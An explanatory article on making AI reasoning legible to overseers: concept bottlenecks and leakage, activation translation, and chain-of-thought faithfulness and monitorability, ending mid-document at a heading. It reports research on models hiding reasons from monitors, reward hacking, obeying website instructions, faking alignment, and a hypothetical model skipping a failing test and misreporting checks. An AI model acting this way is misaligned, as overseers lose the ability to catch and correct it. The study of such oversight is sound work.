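# Should an AI explain itself in human concepts or its own? Tradeoffs for oversight

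## What is the difference between explaining in human concepts and in a model's own?

An explanation of what an AI system did can use human concepts or the model's own. Human concepts are categories for which people already have a word or a definition, such as "bone spur" or "lying". A model's own concepts, or native concepts, are patterns it has learned to represent and use, whether or not people have a word for them. The set of concepts in which a person or a model describes the world is called an ontology, and a model's ontology may differ from that of the people who use it.

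The difference matters to an overseer, meaning a person, or an AI acting for people, who judges what a model is doing and can correct it. The overseer can require the model to decide and reason in familiar terms, which may make it worse at its job. Alternatively, the overseer can let the model use its own terms and try to work out afterwards what they were, though the overseer might get them wrong. Researchers have built working versions of both approaches, and of a hybrid that describes a model's own concepts in ordinary sentences.

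### Activations and native concepts

Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. Anthropic's research post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, then produces words from them. Each list is an activation, the numbers that the network holds at one point in its computation.

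No programmer decides what the numbers mean. Training nudges the network towards outputs that score well and keeps whatever internal patterns help. Many of these patterns resemble human concepts because the training text comes largely from people, but the resemblance can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found that a single number inside a network tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests a new label instead, "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has identified.

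They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and they expect careful inspection to reveal differences even within the overlap. Their example from outside the overlap is whatever lay behind the 37th move by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They illustrate this premise of their argument but do not prove it. They also discuss and reject the rival view that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves. Even if that view is mostly right, an overseer has reason to worry, because a single important concept without a good human label is enough to make an explanation misleading.

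### What an overseer wants from an explanation

According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), effective monitoring lets people detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies. Jordan Taylor's summary of the institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026) says this work includes audits before a model's release, monitoring during training and use, and investigations after an incident. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to review the actions and reasoning text of another.

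Whether an explanation is good depends on how the overseer plans to use it. To check an answer, she needs an argument she can verify, and it hardly matters whether the model reached the answer the same way, because a valid proof is valid however it was found. Detecting misbehaviour requires more, because she needs to know what actually caused the model's behaviour, including anything that would look bad in writing. To correct the system, she needs to be able to change some part of the explanation and predict how that will affect what the model does next.

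Oversight gets harder when the model is better at the task than its overseer. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable in that situation. Taylor considers it more demanding than ordinary oversight because its techniques must be robust enough to train superhuman systems. Even ordinary oversight is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model and found many of them weakening, some faster than they expected.

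### One software change under three designs

Suppose an online shop uses a model to decide whether a software change is safe to merge into the program that customers use. The model was trained on ten years of the shop's own merge decisions. A programmer proposes forty lines that alter how long customers stay logged in. The model wrongly classifies the change as "safe", because with the change in place, a customer's session stays open on the server after she logs out.

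Suppose also that the verdict rests mostly on one native concept, though nobody at the shop knows this yet. The concept combines tidy formatting, a short description and an author whose earlier changes went through without comment. It roughly means "the sort of thing reviewers here wave through." Training produced it because it predicts safety fairly well on most days.

**Constraint.** The shop could have built the model so that it decides only through human concepts. The strict version is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named human concepts through which the decision must pass. The model scores each concept on a fixed list, and a simple rule computes the verdict from the scores. The overseer sees something like this:

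| Concept | Score |
|---|---|
| Touches login code | 0.9 |
| Tests cover the changed lines | 0.8 |
| Accepts new outside input | 0.1 |
| Verdict | Safe |

If she knows that no test covers logging out, she can reverse the verdict by lowering the 0.8 to 0.2. But the list has no row for the wave-through pattern. Perhaps the model doesn't use the pattern, and judges somewhat worse on the many changes where it would have helped. Or perhaps the pattern still affects the verdict, because the model scores test coverage too highly when it recognises the author. In that case, the table leaves out part of the computation.

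A looser constraint is to have the model reason in ordinary language before it answers. The model writes in human words, but it doesn't have to use a fixed list of concepts, and the computation that produces each word is unconstrained.

In **discovery**, the shop doesn't constrain how the model computes, and researchers search the model's activations for native concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature is a direction in the activations that a method has picked out as a candidate native concept. The overseer sees "feature 20,930, strength 8.1; feature 4,117, strength 3.4", along with the past changes where each feature was strongest. She reads thirty examples for feature 20,930, notices that they are all neat, and mislabels it "good code quality", when it is actually the wave-through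 pattern.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders can have unpredictable gaps, and that their features are sometimes difficult to interpret.

**Translation.** The model again computes freely, but a second model turns its activations into sentences. One such system, the natural language autoencoder, also has a model that rebuilds the activations from the text. The overseer reads: "Routine tidy-up from a trusted maintainer. Reviewers will approve. The tests cover logging out." The first two sentences are more useful than anything she got from the other designs, because they point to the author and to the reviewers' habits. The last is false, because no test covers logging out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report similar errors in real translations,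 which tend to get the theme right but invent details. An overseer who can read the code will catch an invented test, but she has no comparable way to tell whether a stated motive is invented.

### Text inside the computation and text after it

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It looks much like the explanation a model gives afterwards when asked why, but it plays a different role in the computation.

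The reason lies in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, information moves only from early layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that a result reached in a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back in. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through it. If the shop's model writes "line 14 clears the cookie but leaves the session record on the server", that line becomes input for everything the model computes next, so deleting it may change the verdict.

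An explanation written after the verdict "safe" can't affect that verdict, though it may still be accurate. Ordinary training also rewards outputs for looking helpful and harmless, which favours a plausible explanation over a true one.

The overseer may not see either of these in its original form. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the raw reasoning, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the polished explanation shown to the user. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that an overseer needs to judge the model's confidence, and it can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

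A chain of thought may not contain the real reasons for an answer, even though it comes before the answer. On an easy task, a model may settle the answer in its activations and then write a justification for it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* and test only on problems hard enough to make the writing necessary. But even necessary writing can omit something that shaped the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that diagnoses patients. The model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers, without mentioning age in the text.

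### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Text is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is legible if the overseer can read it, whether or not it is faithful. It is monitorable if it gives an overseer enough information to detect a given property of the model's behaviour.

The sentence "All tests pass and the change is small, so it is safe" is legible, but in the shop's case it is unfaithful, because the verdict came from the wave-through pattern. Nobody can see this by reading the sentence, and researchers cannot observe the computation directly as a line of reasoning, so they usually test faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a predictor that reads a model's answer and chain of thought for one input, then guesses the model's answer to a similar, altered input.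 The chain counts as faithful to the extent that it improves the guesses. Someone who believed the sentence about the tests would expect a different verdict if the tests failed. If the verdict stays the same when the tests fail but changes when the author's name does, the sentence is a poor basis for predicting it.

Conversely, text can be faithful but illegible, as with accurate private shorthand or reasoning in a language the overseer does not read. Under Emmons and colleagues' scoring, a chain of thought in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and still get full marks for containing every necessary step.

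Text can also be monitorable without being entirely faithful. Suppose the model writes, "The logout test keeps failing, so I will mark it as skipped. I then checked every other line by hand," but it checked nothing by hand. An overseer looking for test tampering will still catch it, because the model wrote that it would mark the failing test as skipped.

Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three AI judges some code, a model's reasoning about its security, the model's final answer and a reference answer. In one case, the model had argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make the program write past the end of its memory. The judges unanimously accepted the argument, but human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Over 59 such tasks, the panel matched the human labels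 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. These results cover only one panel and one kind of problem, so they don't establish how well AI overseers do in general, but they are a reason not to assume that an overseer will notice an error just because the reasoning is readable.

### Four criteria for comparing the designs

Performance comes first because it decides whether anyone will use a method. It covers any accuracy a model loses by having to work in human terms, and the time and money that explanations take. Translation doesn't change the model's accuracy, but Anthropic's translator writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

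The second criterion is faithfulness, as defined above. It applies to a feature's label or a row in a table of concepts as much as to a chain of thought.

The third is coverage of what matters, which means an explanation has to include the factors an overseer would act on. An explanation that made forty true statements about the formatting of the login change but none about logging out would be faithful and nearly worthless. Complete coverage is impossible, and it would not be useful because, as Bürger and colleagues observe, a text that described every influence in full would amount to a transcript of the entire computation.

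The last criterion, robustness, is the hardest to test. An explanation may be accurate only because nobody has yet rewarded the model for how its explanations look. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought directly, to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They also warn that if human raters see the reasoning, their preferences can influence later training even when nobody sets out to grade the reasoning, and that a capable model might deliberately hide its reasons once it can tell that someone is reading. So a good result on the other three criteria holds only for the conditions under which it was measured, and those conditions change if a developer starts to reward clean-looking explanations.

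## What happens when a model must decide through named human concepts?

The online shop's table of scores is a small concept bottleneck, an idea older than modern neural networks. In 2009, researchers built programs that recognised faces and animals using named attributes. Networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon outperformed them, so working through named concepts seemed to reduce accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it did by comparing modern networks that used named concepts with modern networks that didn't.

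### From an X-ray to a grade in two steps

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x). The second, f, turns those scores into the answer, y = f(c). Since f receives nothing except c, the input can affect the answer only through the scores. For a knee X-ray, the scores cover features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of the arthritis.

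Koh and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that the layer held one number per concept. During training, they penalised the network when those numbers differed from labels that people had supplied. The finished model computes the numbers itself, so it needs no concept labels after training.

They compared three ways of training the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images while f learns to predict answers from the true, human-supplied concepts, so f meets g's imperfect scores only when the model goes into use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores, which lets it adapt to g's usual mistakes. In joint training, both learn together by minimising a single sum:

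total loss = Σᵢ [ task loss( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ concept loss( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

Here i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. The task loss measures how wrong the answer is, the concept loss measures how wrong the j-th score is, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, while a very large λ approximates sequential training. For values in between, training can shift a concept's meaning slightly if that improves the answer.

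The X-ray task had 36,369 data points, ten concepts and a grade from 0 to 3. The bird task had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Knee X-rays: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
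| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck slightly improved predictions, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the unrestricted network. But this is close to the best case for the method, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The joint model, which can depart from the human definitions of the concepts, lost the least.

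The bird concepts did help protect against one shortcut, identifying a bird by its background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well.

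### Correcting a concept

This design appeals to overseers mainly because they can change a score and see the answer change. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true labels from their data. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others.

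No radiologist took part in this experiment by correcting the model live, and most of the "true" labels came from a single radiologist's reading. The bird experiment assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute. The results therefore measure how well the models respond to good corrections, and real corrections would be less reliable.

Koh and colleagues also looked for the same concepts in a network trained without the bottleneck. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a concept from a network's activations. The probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, they would not have known how to change one concept without disturbing the rest. If an overseer already knows which concepts she wants, training the model on them seems to work better than searching for them later.

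### What a missing concept costs

Suppose two species are equally common and the concept list gives them identical values. Since f receives the same input for both, it must give the same answer for both, so it will be right about them at most half the time. More data or a larger network can't help, because f's input doesn't contain the difference between the species. In general, f is most accurate when it picks the most common class for each combination of concept values, so its highest possible accuracy is the sum, over all combinations c, of the largest P(c, y) across classes y.

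In the shop, for example, a change that closes the customer's session and one that leaves it open can both score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and no rule based only on those three scores can distinguish them.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues built a toy task where the best possible accuracy can be calculated exactly. Each example has three independent properties, each present half the time, and the model must decide whether at least two are present. If the model knows only two of the properties, it can still answer correctly when both are present or both are absent. But half the time only one of them is present, so the answer depends on the third property and the model can only guess. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%.

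Mahinpei and colleagues used a different measure, AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 0.875, and an ordinary network that received the true values of the two properties reached it. A jointly trained bottleneck model with only those two named concepts scored 0.999, so its scores for the two properties must have carried information about the third.

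### How information leaks through a named concept

Leakage is information that passes through a concept bottleneck but is not part of the named concepts' meaning. Suppose crows and ravens are equally common, and the concept list includes "black wings" but nothing that separates the two species. The true value of "black wings" is 1 for both, but the model outputs about 0.91 for crows and about 0.97 for ravens. Both numbers are good estimates that the wings are black, so an overseer would accept either. But the classifier f can use the difference to tell the species apart, answering "crow" below 0.94 and "raven" above it.

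Suppose there are 100 photographs of each species, and 90 of each have scores on the correct side of the cut-off. The model then identifies 180 of the 200 birds correctly, or 90%. If the designer rounds every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, all 200 scores become 1, f gives the same answer every time, and accuracy falls to 50%, the highest the listed concepts alone allow.

Joint training strongly rewards this behaviour. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, scoring a crow's wings 0.91 instead of 0.97 adds about 0.064 to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model used λ = 0.01, which shrinks the penalty to about 0.0006. Guessing between two species adds 0.69 to the task loss, so avoiding that guess can reduce the loss by roughly a thousand times the penalty. Their bird classifier also received the scores before the step that squeezes them between 0 and 1. On that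 scale, 0.91 and 0.97 are 2.3 and 3.5, which are much easier to tell apart.

Because of leakage, setting a concept score to its true value can also make the model's answer worse. If a crow scores 0.91 for black wings, an overseer may agree that the wings are black and set the score to 1. That pushes the score over the cut-off and changes the answer to "raven". Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that replacing concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error of a knee model they had trained with a very low λ.

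In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues studied the same X-ray and bird tasks using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), they found that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues report that Margeloiu's group attributed the extra information to joint training and suggested training g without reference to the final task.

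That does not fully solve the problem, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained g to score just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both was 0 for every remaining image. They then froze g and trained f to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd and half were even, so the true concept values would have let f do no better than 50% accuracy, but with g's scores it reached 69%.

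A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores reveal roughly where an image sits among all the others, and f can use that information for a task that played no part in training g. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with random concepts that had no real-life meaning, and it increased with the number of concepts. I think this is the most worrying of the early results, because nothing in g's training rewarded it for passing on extra information.

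### Repairs and what each gives up

Rounding the scores to yes or no, known as using "hard" concepts, removes the fine differences that f uses. It also brings back the full loss of accuracy from an incomplete list and discards the model's confidence, so the overseer can't tell a near-certain 0.97 from a doubtful 0.55. Rounding doesn't stop all leakage, either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Twenty-two yes-or-no values can form over four million combinations, more than enough to encode 200 species, so rounding helps only if each value is also correct.

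A side channel is an unnamed path that carries information from the input to f without passing through the concepts. It supplies information the concept list lacks, so accuracy recovers. But Koh and colleagues pointed out that the side channel may also carry information about bone spurs, in which case setting the bone-spur score to 0 no longer shows what the model would do without a bone spur. Adding a side channel also doesn't keep extra information out of the named scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their toy model an unnamed slot for the missing property, the slot did not reliably capture it and sometimes held information about the two named properties instead.

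They also tested a method that forces the concept representations to be uncorrelated. Information still leaked, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as a number and its square can.

Concept embeddings give each concept a list of numbers instead of one score. The overseer still sees a single probability per concept. When she corrects it, the model switches to a different list of numbers, which still carries the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that such models can stay accurate and correctable even when the concept list is incomplete. But the numbers behind the label "black wings" may contain a lot of information besides wing colour, and she can't tell from the label what it is.

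### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who worked on concept embeddings, thinks the field has been wrong to treat all leakage as harmful. Concept labels are expensive, and designers rarely know in advance every concept a task will need, so real lists are nearly always incomplete. With an incomplete list, a leak-free model gives the same partial explanation of the task as a leaky one and gets more answers wrong.

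He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for concepts missing from the list, and if the information about each named concept sits in a known component, so that correcting a concept changes only that component. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers when the true concept values have replaced the predicted ones. This trains the model to use corrections and unnamed information together.

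He tested the idea on the bird photographs with 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unnamed numbers beside the 22 named scores identified 73.3%, predicted the named concepts about as well, and improved when he corrected them. For each species, he also compared the five largest weights in each model's f. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two leak-free models share (4.45). Without the extra training term, they shared only 2.0.

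These results are good evidence that a leaky model can still be corrected, and the leaky model is better for a user who mainly wants the right bird identified. They are less reassuring for someone trying to detect misbehaviour. The gap of 26 percentage points roughly measures how much the better model gains from information that nobody has named. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much that information matters, because hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

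Espinosa Zarlenga also considers it a legitimate concern that leaked information may let f learn shortcuts, but he says this applies to neural networks in general. That is true, but an overseer might have chosen a bottleneck precisely to rule out such shortcuts. At the shop, the wave-through pattern could be encoded in the 500 unnamed numbers. The overseer could correct the test coverage score, see the verdict change as it should, and never learn that the author's name had also affected it.

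### Concept bottlenecks for classifying text

A list of concepts is harder to write for a language model, since text can be about anything. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) briefly surveys several systems in which a language model proposes or refines the concepts. Its own method lets the network learn concept dimensions at several layers, which moves it somewhat from named concepts towards native ones. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds a bottleneck to an already trained model. It runs a name, definition or set of texts for each concept through the model and uses the resulting activation as that concept's direction. In its example of a credit-approval model, the user turns down the concept "Politics" before the computation continues.

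Automatic labels aren't always an option. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) rejects them for proteins because no good general model exists to predict the concepts.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues used only automatic labels. For each of four text-classification tasks, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per task. A separate program then scored how similar each training text was to each concept. With these labels, their bottleneck models trailed an ordinary fine-tuned network by about one to five percentage points. After a step they call automatic concept correction, the gap nearly disappeared. The bottleneck models reached 94.1% accuracy on film reviews, against 94.6% for the ordinary network, and 98.1% on Yelp reviews, against 97.8%.

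The correction step sets a concept's label to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A negative restaurant review that praises the food therefore gets a zero for "amazing flavours". Because the concept labels now contain the answer, the model learns something closer to "amazing flavours, in a review that is positive overall". This is leakage by the definition above, and the designers introduced it through the labels. Some of the recovered accuracy probably comes from it.

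Human raters gave these concepts an average of 4.1 out of 5 for matching the texts that activated them most, but a blurred concept is hardest to notice in texts that match it strongly. In a more revealing experiment, Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced" in the Yelp model, which changed its classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A second language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about price. The remaining 21% might be errors by the second model, or cases where "overpriced" had come to represent more than its name suggests.

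### Concept bottlenecks for writing text

A model that writes text needs far more than a few hundred concepts to choose its next word, so Sun and colleagues placed an unnamed layer beside the named one. This raises the side-channel problem again. To address it, they used a method similar to one Koh and colleagues had suggested. They trained a simple classifier to detect the named concepts in the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail.

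To test it, they turned one concept up and checked whether the model wrote text of that kind. For news topics, this worked 85% of the time with the extra training and 52% without it. For a task with 14 categories, it worked 76% of the time with the training and 21% without it. So without the extra training, the unnamed layer carried much of the information that the named concepts appeared to carry. However, the classifier in this method is linear, so it could miss information in a more complicated form. The named concepts were also just the category labels of each dataset, such as "sport" or "business", and everything else about the text could pass through the unnamed layer.

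Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried a much longer list of concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a concept module between the transformer and its output. For each token, the module computes how strongly every concept is present, multiplies each concept's vector by that strength, and adds the results. Only this sum reaches the output, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible next token.

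They trained models of three sizes with and without the module and found that it reduced performance by a small, roughly constant amount across sizes, which they call a "fixed tax". But many of the concepts in the module have no human label. During training, these unlabelled concepts together learn to reproduce whatever is left of the activation after subtracting the labelled ones. Somebody still has to work out what each one means, as with the dictionaries of features that researchers extract from ordinary models.

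Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that it discovered during training, and a residual path for anything else. On text held out from training, the named and discovered concepts together supplied over 84% of the contribution to the output scores, and the residual supplied the rest. The share from named concepts alone is smaller than that combined figure. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is encouraging, but an average over benchmark questions could easily miss a pattern that matters in one decision out of a thousand. The model beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average with less training compute, though both date from 2023.

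The 84% also covers only the last step of the computation. The module comes after the transformer's layers, which are as unconstrained as those of any other model. For the login change, the module could show how much "software testing" and "approval" each contributed to the score for the word "safe". It would not show why the earlier layers had activated "approval", and the author's name could have influenced that.

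## How much does a readable chain of thought reveal?

A chain of thought can include concepts that nobody listed in advance. The shop's model can write about logging out even though the table of scores had no row for it. But no rule makes it do so, so the overseer needs a reason to expect the important steps to appear in the text. That reason comes partly from the structure of transformers and partly from how developers train them.

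### Why long reasoning has to go through text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many steps in a row before it produces a token. It can do many calculations in parallel at each step, which is enough for some problems. For example, it can total 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Parallel calculation doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before, as in tracing a program where each function decides what runs next. If the trace takes 300 steps and one pass through the layers can manage 100, the model has to write something down at least twice before it finishes.

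*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth. It treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and marks the points where the circuit produces something readable, such as a token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function gives an upper limit on the depth.

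A small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, so the total is 9. The same count gives at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high because much of the extra arithmetic happens in parallel.

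These figures count additions and multiplications, so they don't measure how hard a problem the model can solve without a chain of thought. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives UK AISI's figures on that question. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

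Depth has not grown nearly as fast. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found slow growth among models with public weights, none of which exceeded about 17,000 on their version of the measure. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues think it could be two or three times that of the models just before it. Depth still limits how much models can reason without writing, but they seem to be getting better at using the depth they have, and fewer tasks now force them to write out their reasoning. Architectures that pass activations from one step to the next could reduce the number of such tasks much faster.

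### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for trusting a chain of thought. One is necessity, which combines the argument from depth with an assumption that the model uses words roughly as people do. The assumption is needed because the architecture guarantees that a model uses the text on a hard enough task, but not that the words have their normal meanings. Korbak and colleagues base it on the model's first stage of training, in which it learned to predict human writing.

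The other ground is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Developers of reasoning models have mostly based rewards on the final answer and not on the text before it, so that text can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have written "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Researchers have also used chains of thought to notice when models only pretend to share their developers' goals or pass tests by remembering the answers.

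Habit is the weaker ground because new training or awareness of a monitor could change it. Some evidence suggests that models can't easily drop the habit on request. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning, such as to work through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", only 5% of the time. That model is now old. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave the models explicit instructions, so its result shows what they can do. It published no figure for how often they do this in ordinary use.

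### What models leave out when they use a hint

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers give a model a question it can't answer, along with a hint at the answer. If the model answers correctly, it presumably used the hint, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic's hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, a block of data about the question with the answer filled in, and grading code that accepts only "A".

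Models often fail this test, but the rate depends heavily on how researchers run it. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares two results for DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that the model acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while the later experiment found 74.8%. The later hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in between, and the AI judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Even in the later experiment, the model didn't acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint influenced.

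A chain of thought may also be incomplete without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests to such omissions. Training models to reason at length seems to have helped, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models.

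METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a more basic objection to the test. A model can understand a clue like "the answer is A" in a single pass without writing about it, so a test with such clues can't show whether a model's written reasoning is faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used 131 clues, many of them harder. One gave the answer as the number of letters and spaces in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, which ruled out lucky guesses. They also estimated how confidently each model could work out each clue without writing out its reasoning.

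They then applied two standards. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts text that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This text fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the sum, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic.

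By the strict standard, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B were unreliable even on complex clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without writing out the reasoning.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Arav Dhoot repeated their experiment with 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The rate at which models followed simple hints without disclosing them was well above baseline, but it was close to baseline for hints that required calculation. He also found that whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, so a developer can't assume that a result from someone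 else's model applies to their own.

These results support the argument from necessity, with one reservation about METR's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more openly.

### How unfaithful text can give a model away

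METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. It gave an AI detector the maths problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the runs in which it hadn't. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the model never needed to write about them, even though strict faithfulness was often low for those clues.

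The dream example suggests that false text can be informative when the reader can see that it doesn't support the answer. Someone who reads that the answer to a hard maths problem came from a dream can become suspicious without believing it.

METR's task was probably easier than many real ones. The runs with clues involved problems that the model could not solve, and the honest runs involved problems that it sometimes could, so failed mathematics may have been an obvious sign that a run had used clues. At the shop, a model that approves a change because it recognises the author can often write a good argument for approval in which nothing looks out of place.

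### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

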